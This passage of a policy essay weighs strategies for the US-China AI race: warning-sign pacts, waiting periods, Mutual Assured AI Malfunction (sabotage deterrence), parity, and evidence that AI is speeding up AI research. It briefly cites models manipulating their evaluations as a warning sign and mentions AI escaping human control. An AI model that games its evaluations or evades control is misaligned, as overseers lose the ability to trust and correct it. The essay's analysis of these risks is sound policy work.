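Her pact would list warning signs in advance, which could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, increasingly skilful attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. When the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause before anyone reached it.

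An earlier proposal for companies, *Coordinated Pausing*, works in a similar way. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses certain research. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work until they have analysed the capability and put precautions in place. Wagman's version would take effect earlier, because her triggers include signs that a capability is approaching.

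A pact to slow down only when agreed warning signs appear is easier to sign than a limit on the pace of AI development, because it requires no sacrifice until then. But that delay may also make it harder to keep. The signs would appear just when AI was becoming most valuable, and a government that believed it was about to win would have the most to lose by slowing down. Some signs are also easier to check than others. Outsiders have some chance of noticing a large new data centre, but they would need access to a company's records to learn how much of its research AI was doing.

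Wagman says that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She thinks perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance is the better choice.

### Restraint without a slowdown

Some proposals would restrain how states treat each other's AI programmes without limiting the programmes themselves. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. They would also give public assurances about their intentions, cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest they mean to subjugate others.

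Because promises between distrustful powers are weak, Mazarr combines them with three kinds of insurance. Each of them is meant to make an attack look either unnecessary or pointless:

- Better intelligence about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, so that a government is less likely to panic over a false alarm.
- Continued investment in AI, so that the United States does not fall decisively behind.
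- Resilience, which he considers the most important part. Governments would disperse, conceal and harden AI infrastructure, strengthen cybersecurity and prepare society to keep working through disruption.

Mazarr proposes Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to MAIM. He argues that Cold War peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and he wants AI powers to preserve a similar ability with a wide range of tools.

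All this depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. Mazarr expects it to emerge from a thousand small steps and at different times in different fields. Even a major discovery needs validation, and factories still have to make the resulting products, so he thinks many advantages will take years to become usable. There would then be no single moment when one country could dominate or a rival had its last chance to attack. He concedes that this could change if a single threshold forced one side to confront strategic defeat. The acceleration that alarmed Amodei makes it less safe to assume gradual arrival, though fast progress can still be uneven and spread over many steps.

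Mazarr's plan does more to prevent war than to prevent loss of control. It would let both countries develop AI as fast as they liked, and would rely mainly on society's general resilience, along with alignment work, to protect against a system that escaped human control. Some of its measures also conflict with Amodei's. Concealed and scattered data centres are harder to attack but also harder to inspect, so governments that followed Mazarr's advice on resilience would make a speed limit harder to verify.

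Dialogue requires even less of the two countries. The China specialists Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think that neither country is ready to slow down but that the two "still have plenty to talk about". The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that they set up a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in making the race safer even if it never trusts China, shares its best models or slows its development. Some of this has begun, and in his second essay Amodei welcomes White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

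The columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, counts talks as successful if each side can see what the other fears about AI and what it is doing about those fears. That would make it harder to use suspicion as an excuse for reckless acceleration. She wants the talks kept separate from the wider economic contest, because a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has already warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country. Goldstein and Salib would do nearly the opposite and use economic or technological pressure to obtain a deal. That pressure gives Beijing a reason to sign, but it also makes the warning about containment more believable.

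Talks and hotlines do not limit AI, so on their own they would not be a lasting intermediate outcome. They could still prevent a crisis in which one government mistakes an accident for an attack, and negotiators would need a channel like these before they could discuss limits on how fast AI is developed.

### Whether pacing buys enough time

People who want a longer slowdown or a halt object that Amodei's measures are much too small. Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group does not think developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up safety research. The American lead over China is far too short for a slowdown of that length, so a domestic slowdown would probably have to become international.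 Lifland reads Amodei's second essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough, though Amodei does not say so outright.

The AI Futures Project has also estimated the effects of waiting periods. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates, which are very uncertain. The project assumes that the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, it also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model.

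| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model during each wait. In the group's model, delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities even less, by two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. None of these delays comes close to the year or two that Amodei says would help, let alone the many years that Lifland wants.

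Lifland nevertheless calls waiting periods promising and recommends longer ones. The group also prefers caps on the computing power companies use for AI research to rules that block models whose safety measures lag behind their capabilities. It thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over when to block a model, though it agrees that governments should have the power to do so.

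The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog at 90 km/h, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and wrote that Amodei proposed slowing to about 50 when the driver needed to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised Amodei's proposed speed from 50 to 85 km/h.

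Häggström's comparison is fair if slowing down teaches the driver nothing about where the edge is. Amodei thinks it would teach a great deal. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that researchers can now study existing models to learn both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. The comparison also leaves out rivals, since it has only one car. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

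In practice, Amodei and Lifland therefore differ mostly over who should move first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing, and try to slow China down too. This fallback is close to Amodei's rule that slowing down should use up no more than the lead. If negotiations failed, the two would disagree much less than they do now, although Lifland would expect the result to be far more dangerous.

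### Whether restraint hands the lead to a rival

The opposite objection is that even modest pacing goes too far. President Trump responded to Amodei's first essay by saying that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he allowed for some guardrails but thought winning would itself help address the risks. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the president and his allies dismiss the AI executives' fears as overblown or self-serving, and that global cooperation looks unlikely before a major incident. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown is possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

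The objection is sound against a slowdown by one side alone once that side's lead has gone, and Amodei agrees with much of it. He fears that a Chinese lead would let Beijing dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones, and he wants to keep export controls while seeking coordination. The objection is much weaker against a verified mutual limit, because neither side would gain on the other. Critics can still worry that China would cheat, which is a question of verification, or judge that no such deal is politically available, which could change after an accident.

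Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he questions what it would lose by stopping. One country can have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and trained engineers. If a lead matters only when it is large, durable and militarily usable, giving up a few weeks of it does little harm. This reasoning supports Amodei's argument about small sacrifices better than Amodei's own warnings about China do.

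A very large lead could also be dangerous for the country that holds it. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed American companies were close to AGI, acting before the advantage became durable. Winning the race would also remove the risks only if the winner could control what it had built, and Amodei and Lifland doubt that it could.

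A government that finds both objections partly convincing can still make an agreement easier to reach later. A RAND strategy, summarised by Jack Clark in *Import AI 473* (2026), recommends that the United States keep its options open and fund technology now to verify compliance with possible agreements. This funding would not slow American AI, and without the technology even a president who wanted a speed limit might be unable to tell whether China was complying.

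## The case that mutual threats and parity keep rivals in check

Rival states might slow each other down without a formal agreement. If each can wreck the other's most dangerous AI projects, and both know it, neither gains much by starting one. Rough parity could have a similar effect, since a country that cannot get far ahead has less to gain by racing and gives its rival less to fear.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

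Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named MAIM and gave its fullest defence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect a government that sees a rival racing towards superintelligence to disable the rival's project before it succeeds because, like Aguirre, they think the system would endanger that government whether or not the rival kept control of it.

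*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would respond to any bid for a "strategic monopoly". Its clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no people involved. AI that only assists human researchers would not provoke a response, so ordinary AI products and much military AI could continue.

The response would start small and grow if the rival did not stop. A government might begin with covert sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and then physically attack data centres. The last resort would be hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. This sequence, known as an escalation ladder, gives the other side several chances to back down.

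Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the AI powers' position, for reasons Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their normal work, so they need no new orders. Governments can make the situation more orderly by telling each other what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities, not hardening them, and allowing inspections.

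Threats of sabotage don't deter terrorists, who have no frontier AI projects to lose. The strategy therefore includes nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from such groups. In the remaining part, competitiveness, states use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. This should make them less afraid of falling behind, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a rival that buys a million chips wants to compete or to dominate.

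### What deterrence needs

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, tests the scheme against seven conditions from deterrence theory. The first three items below summarize those conditions. Abecassis mentions the last item only as a subject for further research, but a standoff also depends on it.

- A red line that both sides understand and that a state must cross to get what it wants.
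- A way for the other side to see the crossing in time.
- A response that the threatening state can and will carry out, and that outweighs the gain from crossing.
- Confidence that a state will be better off if it holds back.

Abecassis thinks that fully automated AI research is too late a red line. A state might need very little time to get from acceptable uses, such as AI that writes software by itself, to a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. The line is also blurred because AI takes over research gradually, so a state can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. An earlier line, at the abilities that make automated research possible, is difficult too, because a model that programs better is usually better at AI research, and its own developers cannot reliably predict how good it will be.

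Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't defined "sufficiently", but no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets must do before NATO shoots it down, but the uncertainty restrains Russia anyway.

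These examples show that a vague threshold can deter. But everyone notices a blackout or an incursion, even if nobody knows how large it must be to bring a response. Research may be automated without any event that noticeable.

### Seeing the line crossed

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a rival's AI progress is hard to detect. Chips and data centres are the easiest signs to watch, but they can mislead. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, with far less infrastructure than American developers used for comparable models, partly because of better algorithms. Senior American officials said the release surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and it is spread across many laboratories. Watching them all requires espionage that the other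 side could mistake for theft, or that might be theft.

Attacking by mistake or waiting too long could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and Washington mistakes this for a rush to superintelligence and attacks. Washington could also miss a new model design and do nothing until China was dominant. Each government would know that the other faced this choice between attacking and waiting, which would give both a reason to strike early.

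Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but blame them on the race rather than on MAIM. They argue that governments would fear a rival's hidden breakthrough even if no one had proposed a doctrine of sabotage. This is a fair defence of the proposals for talks and inspections, but it is less convincing for the sabotage itself, because a government with an attack plan ready can do more damage in response to a false alarm than one without.

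"Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes MAIM, suggests that the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect them. Barnett and Scher are more hopeful, noting that states can improve both their monitoring of rival projects and their ability to sabotage them.

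### Whether sabotage would be enough

Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a determined state. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice interference and resume from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have hit. In the war games he describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both continue more slowly. He has not yet seen a game in which cyberattacks or even military strikes stopped AI development.

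He counts this against MAIM, which does fall short as a way to prevent superintelligence. But two powers that keep developing AI at a reduced speed are in an intermediate outcome, although an unpleasant one. The games cannot show how long real governments would tolerate it.

Physical attacks would be harder to limit. Mazarr repeats the main objections from an earlier RAND commentary, co-written with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. Each country has hundreds of AI-related targets, and neither can hit all those in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could also block the attack. Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller expected both sides to watch each other with near-paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

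A state that threatens sabotage may itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Most people also still regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous.

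That attitude may be starting to change. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes a report urging the United States to prepare for possible strikes on Chinese data centres. WinFuture's headline (2026) calls the idea an *Irrer Vorschlag*, German for "crazy proposal". The report shows that the idea has entered policy debate in Washington, but one former official's advice is weak evidence of what a president would do.

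Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also raised a problem with the logic of the threat. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and a state that races and suffers sabotage loses it too, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a state values holding back at *V* and winning the race at *W*. If it races, the sabotage fails with probability *q* and the state wins. Otherwise the state ends up at *V* minus a cost *c*. Holding back is better only if

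*c* > (*W* − *V*) × *q* / (1 − *q*).

To deter a state from racing when sabotage fails one time in ten, the loss from being sabotaged, *c*, must exceed a ninth of the gain from winning, *W*. If sabotage fails half the time, *c* must exceed *W*. If a sabotaged state is no worse off than one that held back, *c* is zero, and any chance of success makes racing worthwhile. A cautious state would be easier to deter, because the risk of losing control of its own superintelligence would lower *W*.

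A state can raise *c* by threatening more than its rival's AI project. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which only makes the forbidden act likely to fail. Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to rely on punishment, because sabotage cannot guarantee that a project fails, and that relying on punishment would make escalation much more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps racing. Sabotage would slow the project and force its owners to spend money on protection. A state that ignored repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions, so others could justify stronger measures. In practice, they expect such a response to deter a state from racing regardless of the consequences.

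### Nuclear deterrence as a comparison

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an obvious red line, warning of an attack, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful: weapons that survive a first strike, retaliation that reliably succeeds, and technology that rarely escapes its owner's control.

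Hendrycks and Khoja argue that much of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misplaced. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it finishes, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. A saboteur therefore doesn't need an arsenal that would survive an attack, and the risk of sabotage can deter a rival even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

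Their answer deals well with the objection about revenge, but its treatment of anonymous attacks conflicts with their claim that a country can use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A laboratory whose training run fails for unknown reasons may not realise that the failure was a warning. In a race between two countries it would probably guess, but governments close to a crisis should not have to rely on guesswork.

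### Whether holding back pays

The value of holding back depends on what the rival does next. If China sabotaged American projects while continuing to race, *V* would be very low for the United States, and Delaney expects Washington would escalate. He also thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. A standoff alone does not guarantee this exchange, and each side would still need a way to prove that it had slowed down.

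American leaders might also refuse to hold back. Wildeford and Delaney sketch an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its data centres and conceals its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

Many of MAIM's critics want stronger defences. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient to avoid disaster whatever the pace of progress. Mazarr's plan to disperse and harden data centres has a similar purpose. MAIM, however, requires each side's projects to remain vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to racing, but warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously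 unstable. A country could create this danger by following advice from both camps, threatening its rival's data centres while hardening its own.

Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

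That outcome could fail to occur in three quite different ways. Delaney's figures imply a 30% chance that China never expects to be disempowered, which could be because it stays close behind, and a 28% chance that it sees the danger but does not act effectively. In the most alarming case, which accounts for the remaining 17% or so, China attacks and the United States refuses to stop. These are one researcher's estimates, but they suggest that MAIM should be taken seriously even though it is not likely enough to rely on.

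### Clarity and parity

Some writers think better information or more equal strength could make rivalry more stable. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about whether faster AI development would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI arrives when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. Each side then assumes the worst, builds up its own strength and frightens the other. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

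Kreps concludes that a faster and more open race could be safer. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a blockade or sanctions might look to the other side. They would need common methods for testing and reporting forecasts, but not a shared system. She assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can observe progress toward it through published tests, computing use and company disclosures.

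Most of the stability in this argument comes from openness, which a slow, open race would also provide. Kreps admits that a country that reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't. Her historical example is also a problem for the argument, because the crises she cites happened after the atomic bomb arrived, and its existence did not make governments' intentions clear. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, governments do not face the long wait that Kreps wants to shorten. He thinks speed itself is the danger, and notes that companies that once held models back for months now often give outside testers only days or weeks.

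*Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from the African Futures programme at South Africa's Institute for Security Studies, argues that rough equality between the United States and China is probably necessary for governing AI, because global rules would need both superpowers' support. It puts China about seven months behind the United States, with a 2.7% difference in model performance, and calls this essentially parity. It cites the precedent of nuclear weapons, which the United States used in war only while no other state had them. The Soviet Union's rise to parity then led to mutual deterrence and eventually to treaties.

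The Cold War precedent suggests that deterrence depended on the weaker side being able to do terrible damage, and that equality mattered more for the later treaties. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and had a much smaller arsenal than the United States for well over a decade, but neither country used nuclear weapons in that time. A seven-month gap in AI is close to parity only while progress is fairly slow. ISS African Futures itself warns that effective rules may come only after a major AI crisis.

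Parity and MAIM can support each other. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argues that the gap between rivals endangers a state, so two countries sure of staying close in capability would have less reason to attack. The same commenter suggests that stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. Theft would be less violent than a strike, but it would spread dangerous capabilities instead of slowing their development.

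### Fear of coming second

The Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign policy think tank, has published the opposite view, that the prospect of shared destruction stops deterring rivals in a close race. On this account, Washington and Beijing are in a "suicide region", where both know that the technology is unsafe but fear a rival's victory more. Because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, each side has an incentive to launch an unfinished AGI before the other can.

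A state still has reason to take a risk seriously when others share it, because its own people would die too. As in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, the better choice between racing and holding back depends on whether the rival would hold back too. The Lowy argument is strong only if the rival will race regardless.

In this argument, a frightened state can also only race or lose. Hendrycks and colleagues start from nearly the same fear but reach a different result because in their account a state can also interfere with its rival's project. Whether a government raced or interfered would probably depend on whether it thought sabotage would work. The doubts about sabotage therefore weaken MAIM and also make a reckless launch more tempting.

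### How long a standoff could last

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect MAIM to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it can prevent a destabilising bid for superintelligence for some years, until states can verify each other's behaviour. They think threats could help bring about verification, because a government that would reject a voluntary limit might accept inspections if the alternative were sabotage. Delaney likewise thinks the survival of a MAIM regime "depends crucially on verification". Without it, each side would worry that the other might start a secret project and feel pressure to start its own first.

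Abecassis proposes making the standoff more stable by moving the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily and attack them more effectively. But such a line would prevent advanced AI altogether and delay some of its benefits. It would turn MAIM from an intermediate outcome into something close to an enforced halt.

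If states keep the later line, technical progress will probably weaken the standoff. Better algorithms would undermine it much as they would undermine a halt based on hardware controls, and developers may learn to spread training across many sites or protect it underground. A state could threaten to attack any large underground data centre, but it could not easily force a rival to keep all its computing power in a few visible places. It would need the rival's consent to do that, which would amount to a partial agreement.

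## The case that no lead will be decisive, and the evidence on it

People who fear AI dominance, or want to threaten sabotage to prevent it, assume that a country far enough ahead in AI could overpower everyone else. If they are wrong, a race can still cause terrible accidents, but no country can win it outright, so none has to fight to avoid losing it. A lead becomes decisive only if it keeps growing as AI takes over AI research and the leader can then turn it into power that a nuclear-armed rival cannot resist, and sceptics doubt both conditions.

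### Why better AI may change the world slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of the sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

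Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that forecasts of superintelligence tend to merge. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, which people and firms must then adopt and spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. If a laboratory doubled the ability of its best model overnight, its country would still have to rebuild factories and retrain soldiers to make use of it. On this view, a country could be a year ahead in AI models and gain little military strength from that lead.

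They reject "fast takeoff", in which AI improves explosively, and consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They describe all this as the outcome they think most typical, but give no probabilities.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want it measured regularly. But they still expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They add that people should then ask how to make trials faster. That is sensible, but it weakens the case for slow change, because a government that thought it was in a race would try hard to remove whatever was slowing it down.

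Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the AI researchers in the 2023 expert survey saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

The argument from slow diffusion is least convincing for AI research, where a company can adopt its own product without persuading any customers. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps. Median use exceeded $600 a day by mid-August, according to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), and was $2,400 a day by October. The argument is much more convincing as a reason why a lead in AI might not quickly become a lead in tanks, ships or missile defences.

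### Fearon on nuclear weapons

Fearon argues, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that even if AI gave one country a massive economic and conventional military advantage, that country still could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear power. To do so safely, it would need either a "splendid first strike", which destroys all the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or a perfect defence against the ones that remain.

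He thinks superintelligence would provide neither. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody can test them under real conditions. The country under threat can also make them harder cheaply, by building decoys, moving its weapons at random, keeping its command computers off any network, and finding other ways to deliver a warhead. Even if an AI designed a first strike that would work, the AI's owners could be certain of that only by launching it.

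Fearon worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons and run propaganda campaigns that tear societies apart. A world where no lead is decisive could therefore still be very dangerous.

### What happens to a three-month lead

Whether a lead grows depends on how the follower's speed changes as well as the leader's. Suppose one developer is ahead by three months of work at today's speed. If both developers keep to that speed, the lead stays at three months.

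Now suppose that AI does more and more of the research, so the leader's speed doubles every six months. After *t* months the leader has made (6 / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/6) − 1) months of progress at the original speed. That is about 26 months of progress in the first year and 130 in the first two. The follower might stay at its old speed, perhaps because it lacks chips, or it might accelerate in the same way three months later, when its own AI becomes good enough. The table gives the lead in each case, in the same units.

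| Months from now | Neither accelerates | Only the leader accelerates | The follower accelerates three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 3 | 17 | 10 |
| 18 | 3 | 46 | 20 |
| 24 | 3 | 109 | 41 |

When both accelerate, the follower stays three months behind, but after two years those three months contain over 13 times as much progress as they did at the start. A constant lag in time therefore does not show that the gap in capability is stable. When only the leader accelerates, the lag itself grows to about 13 months after two years.

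A single jump in speed has a much milder effect. If the leader doubles its speed once and the follower takes a year to do the same, the lead grows to 15 months of progress at the original speed, or seven and a half months at the new speed, and then stops growing. The evidence on AI research therefore needs to show whether the leaders are still speeding up, as well as whether they have sped up.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

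OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers what the company puts into research with agents, how its researchers work, and what they produce. The Rundown AI's summary of it, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), reports that in October agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%.

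AI agents' success rate depends heavily on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

These are success rates on the work that researchers chose to hand over. The work they chose changed during the year, so some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at picking suitable tasks. The figures also don't measure how fast OpenAI's models improve. Even if agents did 46% of all research work instantly and the other 54% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.9 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90% of the work instantly.

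OpenAI's September report similarly argues that as automation progresses, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Computing power is another limit, since testing ideas requires experiments that run on chips. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed needed at least one human intervention.

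The November charts contain some support for a bottleneck. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, points out that researchers' use of coding tools rose about 900% after July while the number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. One would expect this if chips had become the limit, but it is not conclusive, because agents could also help researchers run better experiments instead of more of them.

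Agents may be starting to help with ideas too. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about agents' judgement and said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind its GPT-6 Astra model. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure progress at Anthropic directly. It found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wider interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck ahead and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement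 less than a year away.

In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa reaches a compatible result from different data. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone make individual researchers there more than twice as productive. But researchers may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish, so overall progress may speed up by less.

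In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to explain that change. Anthropic's models sped up in a similar way in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, mainly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards it for succeeding, and Anthropic did so later.

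Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also finds that capabilities accelerated on most of the measures it examined around the time reasoning models arrived. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers may not have aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions.

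If nostalgebraist is right, a single jump describes the past two years better than repeated doubling, and the follower eventually made the same jump. METR's explanation makes a growing lead more likely, because better models would keep speeding up the research that produces them. Both explanations could be partly true. A few more months of data should help distinguish them, because if there was a single jump, Anthropic's rate of improvement should now stay roughly constant.

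In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

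Then, in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile if they describe the same months, but they could both be true if AI's help kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, or if that help became important only after October. The index cannot distinguish these possibilities because it tracks only how good the models are.

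Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Forecasters often extrapolate from the length of the tasks AI can complete on benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates of that length are 33 times what OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times what Google observed. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and Naam finds that the gap between forecast and practice is growing. This is good evidence that AI will take longer to replace human researchers than those forecasts imply. But OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement on real work, so a forecast that badly overstates what AI can do can still be only somewhat wrong about the direction of progress.

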